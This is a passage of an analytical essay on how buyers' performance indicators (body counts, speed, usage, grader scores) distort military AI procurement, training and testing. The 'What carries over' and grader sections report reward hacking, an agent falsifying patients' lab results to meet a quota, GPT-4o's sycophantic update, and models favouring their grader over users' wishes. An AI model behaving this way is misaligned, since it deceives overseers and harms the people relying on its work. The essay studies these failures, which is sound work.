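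Multitask theory therefore explains the damage well, but a manager who understood it would avoid strong rewards for a poor indicator. Nannerup and Olsen (2014), in *Multitasking and performance measurement*, describe a case in which a well-informed employer would rely on one anyway. The employer can reward effort on one particular activity, a measure of the outcome, or both. The employer uses the outcome measure more when there are several tasks to cover or the agent knows things the employer doesn't, even if the measure is poorly correlated with the actual outcome. A rough measure of the whole job can be better than a precise reward for one part of it. This argument supports using imperfect outcome measures, but not a count of nominations, which rewards only one part of the job.

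### Informing leaders and motivating troops

An indicator can be useful for understanding a situation but bad for directing people's work. *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) separates these two uses in a model of war. Political and military leaders want a result they can't observe directly, so they use a metric, which both informs them and motivates the armed forces.

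Their example has a commander who can see whether the enemy is weak or strong, and leaders who can't. The right choice is a direct attack on a weak enemy and an indirect attack on a strong one. (The paper's notation is inconsistent about the order of action and enemy, so the values here follow its explanation.)

| Enemy and attack | Value to leaders | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, direct | 20 | 1 | 0 |
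| Weak, indirect | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong, direct | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong, indirect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under metric 1, a commander who wants the highest score always chooses correctly, but the score is then always 1, so the leaders can't tell whether they are getting a value of 20 or 2. Under metric 2, the commander always chooses wrongly, attacking a weak enemy indirectly for a score of 1 and a strong one directly for a score of 2. Leaders who understand this can work out from the score exactly which enemy they face.

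Blanken and Lepore then suppose that a force is one of two types. One pursues the leaders' real goal whatever the metric, and the other pursues the metric. If the force is the second type but the leaders think it might be the first, they will choose a metric that is too heavily weighted toward information. They will also be too optimistic about any given score. Let $V_0$ be the value achieved by a force that pursues the goal, $V_1$ the value achieved by one that pursues the metric, $m$ the score, and $\beta$ the probability that the leaders give to the first type. Their estimate is

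$$\beta\,E[V_0\mid m]+(1-\beta)\,E[V_1\mid m]$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force scoring 100 on the metric achieves a value of 10 if it pursues the goal and 4 if it pursues the metric. Leaders who think the two types equally likely will estimate 7, even when the force is pursuing the metric and the true value is 4. The proof applies only to metrics that respond to battlefield conditions in the same direction as the real goal.

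The multitask model's remedy of weakening rewards does not work if, as Blanken and Lepore assume, soldiers always work at full effort. A reward then only has to affect where they direct that effort, and a medal or a better posting is enough to direct all of it toward the metric.

They use the Second World War as their example of a force that shared its leaders' goal. Most American soldiers were draftees who had to serve until the war ended, so they needed to win to go home. Everyone also understood how destroying enemy forces would lead to victory, so leaders could choose metrics solely for the information they provided. In Vietnam, soldiers went home after one year however the war was going, while career officers could earn promotions through the body count. No one knew how military force would produce a stable South Vietnamese government. Official statistics put the crossover point in December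 1966. The following November, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, spoke publicly of light at the end of the tunnel, and President Johnson's popularity rose ten points in a month. The Tet Offensive began about ten weeks later.

Overconfidence of this kind could prolong a war by keeping leaders committed to a failing strategy. But Blanken and Lepore don't derive that result. They assume from the start that better information and better incentives reduce the future cost of the conflict. The two wars they examine illustrate the model but differed in too many other ways to test it.

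Shared goals also don't guarantee good indicators. British officials wanted to save merchant ships but at first judged the ships' guns by how many aircraft they shot down. The leaders in the model are honestly mistaken about their troops, whereas headquarters in Saigon pressed its own analysts for a lower estimate of enemy strength. The optimism in Vietnam came partly from misreading a metric and partly from choosing the number that looked better.

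### Nobody to measure the results

Results often arrive after the people responsible have moved on. Field officers in Vietnam served short tours, and Dell and Querubin's estimate of what bombing had done to hamlets came more than four decades after the war.

Results also have many causes. *Military Assessment Overview*, a course text for military analysts, points out that a large increase in troops may leave insurgent activity unchanged, while a minor assassination can start a war. Opponents and local people adapt as well. A commander judged by results could therefore suffer or be promoted because of luck.

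Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a respectable reason to reward output in such cases. For a single task that doesn't affect the others, the best reward is

$$w=\frac{B}{1+rC\sigma^2}$$

where $B$ is the value of a little more effort, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $C$ is how fast extra effort becomes more costly, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of luck in the measure. If $B$, $r$ and $C$ are all 1, the best reward falls from 0.8 when $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 to 0.2 when it is 4. An employer may thus put more weight on a precise count than on a noisy result, even knowing that the result matters more. The mistake comes when the count draws effort away from something else, which this formula leaves out.

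Even leaders who want outcome measures may have nobody to produce them. In Small Wars Journal's *MOE as a Chimera* (2026), Colonel Jeremy Mushtare argues that US Army leaders constantly demand measures of effectiveness but that the Army has never built the expertise to develop them. Most of its theater armies and corps, the large headquarters that run campaigns, have no assessment team or assessor posts. Staff officers often do the work on top of their main jobs. Sometimes an operations research officer does it, who knows statistics and modeling but is typically the only one on the staff and has other duties.

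In 2022, Mushtare's team had to assess a large exercise with a partner country in the Indo-Pacific. The command relied on social media posts and online news, the data its tools made easiest to get. A crisis over Taiwan dominated the coverage midway through the exercise, and the staff concluded that the exercise had "limited impact". Intelligence and diplomatic reports suggested instead that it was influencing the partner and complicating the adversary's planning.

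According to Mushtare, Army manuals explain when to assess and how to organize the staff, but give little help with choosing indicators or separating cause from coincidence. He criticizes the manual *Operation Assessment* for showing finished examples without explaining how to develop them. The air-superiority plan that borrows its measures from a ground war illustrates this problem. He also notes that the Army treats battle damage assessment, the estimate of what an attack did to its target, as specialist work with validated methods, but leaves judgments about deterrence or a partner's behavior, which people can't see from the air, mostly to intuition.

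Mushtare writes from experience and from reading the manuals, and doesn't count how often assessments go wrong. But apparently nobody used the hamlet data to check the bombing in Vietnam, which partly supports him. More data or another vendor's dashboard would not have supplied the missing analysis.

### What carries over to a trained model

The multitask problem applies to AI models as well as to the people around them, whereas explanations that depend on careers, tours of duty or families apply only to the people. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a version of the problem for AI. They assume that a model has limited effort to allocate, such as computation, and that its developer's tests cover only some of the qualities the developer wants. If the score influences the model's behavior at all, the model will generally put too little effort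 into the qualities that the tests leave out.

In their model, a quality with true importance $w_i$ has an effective weight of

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the tests cover it}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if they don't}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the weight that the tests give it and $\lambda$ is how far the tests, instead of the developer's real aims, drive the model. Take two qualities of importance 0.5 each, and tests that give the first a weight of 1 and ignore the second. With $\lambda=0.5$, the effective weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the model puts 90% of its effort into the first quality, when an even split would be best.

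The proof gives the direction of the distortion but not its size in any real system. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the problem shrinks when the same effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities. They add that models have an advantage over human staff, because developers can often calculate how sensitive an automated scorer is to each quality and so predict which qualities the model will neglect before anyone uses the model. However, a fixed wage has no obvious equivalent for a model.

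How hard a model searches for high scores also matters, and the effect depends on the kind of error in the indicator. Suppose again that a target's score is its true worth plus an equally variable random error, both following a bell curve. The best-scoring of 10 targets will be worth about 1.1 points more than average, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7 points more. The score overstates the worth of the top target by more as the search widens, but searching harder still finds better targets. Suppose instead that one target in 1,000 has a feature that causes the software to give it a score of 10, though it is worth no more than average. The chance that a group of 10 includes such a target is 1%. A group of 10,000 will almost certainly include at least one, and one of them will rank first.

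El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure further depends on how likely very large errors are. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimization becomes useless, while in the strong form it does harm. In the invented example, harm would follow if the feature that fooled the software were common on ambulances. An analyst who looks at ten candidates a day might never encounter the fault.

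In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside adversarial failure, in which a model manipulates its proxy, because the models it studied were not capable enough to do this. Since then, an agent in a simulated clinical trial has overwritten patients' laboratory results to meet a quota. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a model will gain more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing it well. They offer only a partial argument for this, separate from their proofs.

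Blanken and Lepore's warning about optimism applies directly to buyers. A model trained only on an indicator resembles their second type of force, so a buyer who assumes that it optimizes for the mission will read too much into a high score. The shortage of assessors applies equally to developers, because someone has to find out what the results were before a developer can train a model on them.

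## How does a buyer's indicator become the system's objective?

Buyers rarely write objective functions. If a buyer's indicator shapes one, it does so through a series of decisions by different people, most of whom never see the training code. The table lists the usual steps in order, with the public evidence that indicators pass through each one.

| Step | What someone decides | Who usually decides | Public evidence |
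|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Which problem matters and what success means | Senior leaders | Direct |
| Requirement document | What the system must do | The office running the purchase | Indirect |
| Bid scoring | Which qualities win the contract | Contracting officials | Direct for one criterion, speed of delivery |
| Label | Which past record counts as the right answer | The developer, often using the deployer's data | Thin |
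| Objective function | How heavily to penalize each kind of error | The developer's engineers | Thin for military systems, direct at AI companies |
| Alert threshold | How high a score must be to reach a person | The deployer or the vendor | Direct for British police, thin for armed forces |
| Screen layout | What the user sees first | The vendor's designers | Thin |
| Staff targets | How much people must use the system | Managers and commanders | Direct for companies, thin for armed forces |
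| Renewal | Whether to expand, keep or drop the system | Budget officials | A direct order, but little on actual decisions |

### What the Pentagon asked for

The best public document on the first and last steps is a January 9, 2026 AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), formerly called the US Department of Defense. In it, the Secretary starts seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.

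The Secretary tells the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to set "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven projects and to focus on them in monthly reports to two senior officials. Both measure throughput. Deployment velocity is how fast software reaches its users. The memo does not define operational cycle time, which is presumably how long a task such as planning a strike takes. The stated reason is that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

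Speed can be part of the result an army wants. Suppose a missile launcher moves every 30 minutes. A headquarters that needs an hour to approve a strike will always miss it, so cutting the hour to 20 minutes is a gain. Cutting the 20 minutes to five might catch a few launchers that were about to leave, but it removes 15 minutes in which someone could have noticed a school next door. Every minute saved counts the same in a cycle-time metric.

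The memo also orders CDAO to establish "AI system usage and mission impact metrics", which sounds more like a request for outcome measures. The department will base decisions about future funding and which tools to retire "principally" on these metrics. Mission impact is an outcome term, but the memo doesn't define it, and the department doesn't seem to have published a definition since.

Usage figures, however, are plentiful. In April 2026 an official said GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million "discrete users" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and by June it had 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). CDO Magazine relays a count, made when there were 1.3 million users, of more than 57 million prompts sent, over 6.9 million documents uploaded and more than 870,000 agent sessions run.

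Many of the platform's users are probably occasional ones, although The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the 1.5 million as daily users. Since the platform opened in December 2025, 1.3 million people have sent 57 million prompts, or about 44 each. If 1.5 million people each sent one prompt a day, they would reach 57 million in 38 days.

If officials are supposed to fund projects based on usage and mission impact, but only usage is measured, they will tend to decide based on usage. A chatbot that a million people use to draft memos would then rank above a tool that helps 200 planners avoid striking the wrong building.

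A good definition of mission impact may not arrive soon. The DoD Inspector General found that the implementation plan the department's 2023 AI strategy required from CDAO was still a draft in June 2024, as was an AI policy the deputy secretary had ordered in February 2022. CDAO also has a conflict of interest, much like the units that reported body counts in Vietnam, because it is responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI and must now write the metrics for judging that adoption. The 2025 reorganization may have added to the emphasis on speed. CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary but now sits under the department's research and engineering chief. One of CDAO's leaders says this helps it move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), though some analysts had warned that the move could sideline AI work.

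One shortcut is to calculate impact from performance indicators the organization already has. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has a framework for choosing which military tasks to hand to AI, which it applies to naval aviation. Analysts rank each step of a flight mission by how much it affects the organization's indicators, rank it again by risk, and combine the two rankings into an "Impact Score". The risk ranking can include safety, so it may account for things the indicators miss, but a task that no indicator covers still starts at a disadvantage. If a headquarters counts nominations but not what strikes achieved, a tool that speeds up nominations will score higher on impact than a tool that checks the results.

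### What the contract leaves out

Once leaders have stated a need, a program office turns it into documents that vendors can bid on. Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm, said in Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that would reduce civilian harm, and so don't get them. Armed forces keep most of their requirement documents from the public, so outsiders can't easily check his claim.

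Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, reach a compatible conclusion by examining the acquisition rules. They followed a hypothetical program called Targeting AI, which combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. At five points, they asked whether the rules specify clearly enough what a program office should write down, who is responsible and what should trigger a decision. For comparison, they assessed an ordinary flight-planning program at the same five points.

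| Concern | Guidance for Targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Where training data came from, how good the labels must be, how to track versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Nothing major, if the office also finds and uses CDAO's separate AI guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Upkeep after delivery | Partial | How to detect falling performance, and when to retrain |
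| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review confirming that people can supervise and override the system |

The ordinary rules were generally good enough for the flight planner, which works from fixed logic and official data about weather, aircraft and airspace. The rules had gaps when performance depended on what a model had learned. A program office could fill those gaps by writing its own conditions, but "the government must already know to ask for them". If it doesn't, Lugo and Davis expect the office to fall back on local expertise or on whatever approach the contractor prefers.

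This could explain why a speed metric gets through the process more easily than a safety feature. The memo sets a metric for speed and requires a monthly report on it to senior officials, but it doesn't require the planning documents to include a paragraph on label quality. Good labels or a working override could therefore be left out without anyone at the Pentagon deciding against them.

The study has clear limits. One team member with experience in defense purchasing did the coding, and the list of documents dates from November 2025, before the memo. The two researchers also didn't examine any real contracts, so the study shows that a program office can follow the rules and leave these things out, but not how often offices do so. Some of the guidance is helpful, such as a White House memorandum from April 2025 that encourages agencies to write continued monitoring into AI contracts and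 to set standards that a new version must meet before deployment.

### How the bid rewards speed

The January memo contains an unusually direct example of an indicator entering bid scoring. CDAO must arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use "within 30 days of public release", and this "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". If one vendor can deliver a new model in 20 days and another takes 60 because it first tests each model on the department's own tasks, the faster vendor has an advantage before anyone compares the quality of the advice.

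The rule's purpose is sensible because AI models have been improving quickly, and a military that uses year-old models may be giving its staff worse tools than its opponents have. A vendor with early access could also finish its checks before the public release. But the memo lists testing among the possible "blockers", and it sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. A program office that wants more than 30 days for checks will have to argue for the extra time.

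Frequent replacement also makes outcomes harder to measure, whereas a usage count is ready the same day. If a vendor releases a model every three months, and it takes six months to find out whether a series of strikes weakened the enemy, the department will have replaced the model twice by the time the result arrives. It can still learn from the result, for instance about its own procedures or about faults that the models share, but it learns less about the model now in use.

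The memo orders CDAO to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion, alongside speed of delivery. It doesn't specify how to weigh either criterion against price or accuracy, so we can't tell how often 30-day delivery will decide a contract.

Vendors can learn what a buyer values before any formal bid. CDAO said it would publish draft metrics for Open DAGIR, an earlier program meant to help software from different companies work together, partly to help industry "understand where to focus". Vendors may also shape the buyer's indicators. According to the Brennan Center, defense AI spending increasingly goes to a handful of firms whose influence on policy is growing. If such a firm helps officials define a need, the indicator may from the start describe what the firm's product already does well.

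### What counts as the right answer

An indicator can probably do the most lasting damage through the choice of training label, which is also one of the hardest steps to see from outside. The memo lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among America's advantages in AI. It gives the armed services 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data, and requires anyone who refuses a CDAO data request to justify the refusal within a week. Developers will therefore probably get more old records to train on. What a model learns from those records depends on which column developers use as the label.

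Suppose a headquarters has records of 1,000 past nominations. Analysts confirmed 700 of them, commanders approved 400 for attack, and 250 have a damage report. The confirmations are the most plentiful label and the easiest to use. A model trained on the approvals would learn to predict what commanders approve, including any habit of approving whatever was easiest to justify. The damage reports come closer to measuring results, but they cover only attacked targets and omit the 600 nominations that commanders turned down, some of which may have been more valuable.

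Armed forces seldom publish the labels used to train targeting systems, so there is little direct evidence that an indicator has become a label. Lugo and Davis show why a bad choice of label could be hard to undo. They warn that if nobody is responsible for producing and maintaining the labels, a program may field a first version and then be unable to retrain it. The government also has to negotiate early for the right to use and modify training data. A buyer who realizes after two years that confirmations were the wrong label may no longer have the records or the rights needed to replace them.

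The engineers who write the objective function then decide how much each error counts. They might penalize a missed target and a false alarm equally because nobody told them otherwise. Someone can partly correct this later by changing the decision threshold, but only if they know how serious each error is.

### When more valid targets is the wrong choice

Suppose there are 1,000 objects in an area and 100 of them are valid targets. The same software can run at two settings.

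| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects flagged | 120 | 300 |
| Valid targets flagged | 80 | 95 |
| False nominations | 40 | 205 |
| Valid targets missed | 20 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are valid | 67% | 32% |
| Share of all objects sorted correctly | 94% | 79% |

If the buyer counts nominations, setting B wins by 300 to 120. A more careful buyer counts only valid nominations, and B still wins, by 95 to 80. But B produces 165 more false nominations in order to find 15 more valid targets. Let $v$ be the value of a valid nomination and $c$ the cost of a false one. Setting B is better only if

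$$95v-205c>80v-40c,$$

which simplifies to $15v>165c$, or $c<v/11$. A false nomination has to cost less than one eleventh of what a valid one is worth. By counting valid nominations alone, the buyer has in effect set $c$ to zero. By counting all nominations, the buyer has given a false one the same value as a valid one.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single object. If $p$ is the probability that it is a valid target, flagging it is worthwhile when $pv>(1-p)c$, or

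$$p>\frac{c}{v+c}.$$

When $c$ is one eleventh of $v$, the cutoff is one in 12. That is also the share of valid targets among the 180 extra objects that setting B flags. (A setting between A and B might be better than either, because some of those 180 objects are likelier than others to be valid.)

The value of $c$ depends on what happens after the software raises a flag. If analysts catch every mistake, a false nomination wastes only their time. If each check takes ten minutes, setting A requires 20 hours of checking and setting B requires 50, so each of the 15 additional targets takes two extra hours of checking. That may well be worthwhile when the target is a missile launcher.

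But suppose the analysts have only 20 hours. If they start with the highest scores, they will check the same 120 objects as under setting A and gain nothing from B. If they take the flags in random order, they will get through 120 of the 300 and find about 38 valid targets, fewer than half as many as under A. If they check all 300, they will have four minutes for each and will probably miss some false nominations. A false nomination may then lead to the bombing of someone's home, and destroying a truck park can't plausibly be worth 11 times as much as avoiding that.

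A stated success rate doesn't specify the objective either. GovConWire reports that CDAO's chief, Cameron Stanley, has compared the office's approach to the early days of the targeting system Maven, when the team aimed for 80% success and then improved the software through trial and error with its users. The meaning of 80% depends on what the team counts. Setting A finds exactly 80% of the valid targets. Setting B sorts 79% of all objects correctly, which is nearly the same figure, but two-thirds of its flags are wrong, and software that never flagged anything would sort 90% correctly.

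The British custody-photo search is still the best public evidence of an indicator changing a real threshold. Police chiefs reversed an increase in the threshold after forces complained about losing leads. No comparable record is available for a military system. Armed forces would also find it harder to compare two settings, because filling in the bottom half of the table requires someone to check afterwards which objects were valid.

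### Using the system, and keeping it

What the user sees first can matter as much as the threshold. Without changing the model, a designer who has to reduce minutes per decision might put the ten highest-ranked targets on the opening screen, make "confirm" the default button and move the contrary evidence to a second page. There is very little public evidence about whether indicators have influenced military screens in this way. According to Lugo and Davis, no required step in the purchasing process would reliably catch such design choices, since a program can move from planning to development without anyone showing that an operator can meaningfully supervise the software.

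Stanley and the memo both rely on feedback from users. An analyst notices a slow screen at once, but whether a target was worth attacking may become clear only months later, or never. The memo calls for feedback "within days not years", which will bring in complaints about problems like slow screens much more reliably than evidence about whether targets were worth attacking.

Pressure to use AI also reaches units and their commanders. The memo lists adoption rates among the "decisive variables", and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI risk a budget review. ExecutiveGov reports that CDAO has set up a task force for a 180-day trial that places technical experts inside operational units to speed up their use of GenAI.mil. These experts might well notice when a tool is useless, but a commander trying to protect an exercise's budget has less reason to mention it. These measures are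 not personal quotas like the 200 monthly queries at the medical-device company, and there is no good public evidence yet that American units pad their use of AI.

Renewals influence what vendors optimize, because vendors learn from what a buyer keeps. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a long-term status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). The public record doesn't show how much any particular metric contributed to that decision. The January memo ties future funding to usage and mission impact, but no published budget decision shows the rule being applied. Some civilian contracts link funding to a metric much more directly by paying the vendor for each customer query its software resolves.

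A buyer can turn an indicator into an objective just by choosing which tools to renew. Suppose a department tries five tools, keeps the two with the most users, and repeats this every year. After a few rounds, it will have tools that are very good at attracting use, even if no developer trained a model on usage. Some will be popular because they help, but others may be popular because they are quick and agreeable, and the buyer can't distinguish between them from the usage count.

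### Customers who write the grader

AI companies have also created a much shorter route, on which a customer's indicator goes straight into training. In May 2025 OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to outside developers. The customer supplies a set of tasks and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the answers. The model attempts each task, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In a common version of the method, the model produces $k$ answers to the same task, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and training pushes each answer up or down according to

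$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j.$$

An answer that beats the average becomes more likely and one that falls below it becomes less likely.

Suppose a military customer has a model draft courses of action (proposed plans for a task) and writes a grader that scores each plan by how quickly it gets from detection to strike. Three drafts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so training favors the first draft by 0.3 and disfavors the third by the same amount. If the first draft was fastest because it left out a check for civilians nearby, training will make that omission more common, even if the customer didn't want it, because the grader gives no points for the check.

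This route is at least easier to inspect than the long one. The grader is written down, one party is responsible for it, and a customer with good records of results could build those into the score. OpenAI's guide to graders also suggests comparing the grader's scores with human experts' judgments of the same answers, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader will do well on the first and badly on the second. This check requires paying experts, which is part of what customers hope to avoid by automating the scoring.

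OpenAI has itself had trouble with an indicator used in training. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

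A calculation with invented numbers shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.7 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has a weight of $1-w$, the frank answer scores $0.7-0.2w$ and the flattering one $0.4+0.5w$. The frank answer wins by 0.62 to 0.60 at a weight of 0.4, but the flattering answer wins by 0.625 to 0.61 at 0.45. A team could raise the weight several times, see the frank answer win each time, and conclude that the next increase is safe too.

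OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the flattery. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and released the model based on the favorable results. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was also a weak check on the ratings, because both measured whether users were pleased. An army that trains a planning tool on officers' ratings and then approves it because officers like it would have the same problem.

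The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update contained several changes and OpenAI's explanation is its own judgment after the fact. Still, it is one of the best-documented examples of an easily collected indicator entering a training objective and making a widely used product worse.

A later experiment tested whether models learn to follow the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which its behavior followed. The later versions followed the grader more often.

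For a buyer, stating the real goal clearly may therefore not be enough. Even if the contract and the instructions both say that protecting civilians comes first, a model with more of this kind of training may be more inclined to follow a grader that rewards only speed. The evidence comes from a single run in which the researchers deliberately created a conflict between grader and user, and the safety training that companies normally add might reduce the effect. The finding also applies mainly to systems built on large language models, which can pick up information about who scores them and what the scorer rewards. Software that only identifies vehicles in satellite images can still learn from bad labels, but it doesn't have information about its grader that it could act on.

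## How do buyers' indicators enter the tests that systems must pass?

A grader can also score a finished system, and the score may decide whether the buyer accepts it. An evaluation suite is the set of tests that a system must pass before or during use. It needs tasks, a baseline to compare the results with, a scoring rule and a pass mark. A buyer who mainly cares about minutes per decision might fill in the four parts like this:

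| Part | Likely choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Many short problems in which the target is already known | Whether to attack the target at all |
| Baseline | A crew doing the same job by hand | How a crew with more time or training would do |
| Scoring rule | Time until the first workable plan | How much better one workable plan is than another |
| Pass mark | Half the crew's time, with no more errors | How serious each error is |

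Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the result can depend more on the baseline than on the software. A tool that produces workable plans 70% of the time would pass against a tired crew that gets 50% right but fail against a well-trained crew that gets 85% right.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are the best public example of a military buyer making these choices. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software companies and a team of Air Force coders build tools for one kind of decision. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control center, then try the tools. The tasks come from the Air Force's own model of command. DefenseScoop reports that this model has 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management.

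DASH 1, in April 2025, compared crews' performance with new software to their own performance with existing tools. According to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official press release, the crews first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the software. Average decision time fell to about a seventh, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was on par with the humans'. Because the crews used the software second, some of the gain in speed may be due to practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

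The task in DASH 2, held in July 2025, was to choose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The release again reported accuracy on par with human performance.

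Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the sprints, was more guarded with reporters that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software had produced 10 in about eight seconds, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said a plan might, for example, assign an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

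Estimates of the speed-up in DASH 2 vary widely. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold speed-up. Breaking Defense compared the time per plan and got 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put it at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The Air Force doesn't seem to have explained why the figures differ.

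None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the software's work. By Claude's numbers, people needed a little over five minutes per plan and the software less than a second. If someone then spends two minutes checking each plan, the totals are about 7.3 minutes for people and 2.0 minutes for the software, so the software's 400-to-1 speed advantage shrinks to less than 4 to 1. A buyer who wants faster decisions would then gain more from making plans easier to check than from generating them faster.

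The number of options has a similar problem. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take five hours to check at one minute each. In practice a crew would look only at the top of the list, since the software ranked its recommendations. The published results give the overall quality of the recommendations, but not the quality of those at the top.

A crew also can't count on the second option being good when the first is bad. For example, a tool that doesn't account for cloud might recommend only infrared weapons on a cloudy day. Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, so about two-thirds of its errors had the same cause. If errors were independent, the chance that the top three options were all bad would be 0.3 cubed, or under 3%, but it could be as high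 as 30% if one fault affected all three together.

### The best tool against the typical crew

In DASH 3, in the fall of 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes, and evaluators considered 48% of their plans viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

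That compares the best tool with typical human performance. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published the average tool's score or the best crew's. Picking the winner by its score also exaggerates how good it is. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing workable plans 80% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The top tool will score about 91% on average, purely by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but a buyer shouldn't expect 97% from the next tool, or even from the same one on new problems.

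Ohlund listed other caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

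It is fair for the baseline to include stress, because real crews will be under stress too, but less fair for it to include unfamiliar equipment. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The two minutes don't include that work, which somebody would have to repeat when the data changed. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

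DASH 3 also provides little evidence about whether the tools had overcome the problem with cloud. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield or delaying a flight. A tool could do well on those problems and still choose the wrong sensor for the conditions.

### What counts as a viable plan?

The Air Force doesn't seem to have published who judged the plans in DASH 3, what rule they followed, or whether they knew which plans came from software. "Viable" could mean that the aircraft have enough fuel to reach their destination, or that an experienced commander would choose the plan. A tool might score 97% under one rule and 60% under the other.

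A much smaller study published its rating rule, so outsiders can see how uncertain its numbers are. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated 15 answers to questions about air tactics, five from each of three models, on a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). One model's answer to one question had a mean rating of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 1.00. With three pilots, the ratings must have been 3, 4 and 5, so a reader can tell that the experts disagreed about that answer. The study is too small to show which model is best, but readers can examine its numbers in a way they can't examine the 97%.

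The share of viable plans also differs from the share of problems solved. If a crew offers three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 86%. The commander still has to recognize a viable one, which is harder under time pressure, so the 48% figure matters too. A buyer would want to know how often the plan the commander chose was sound.

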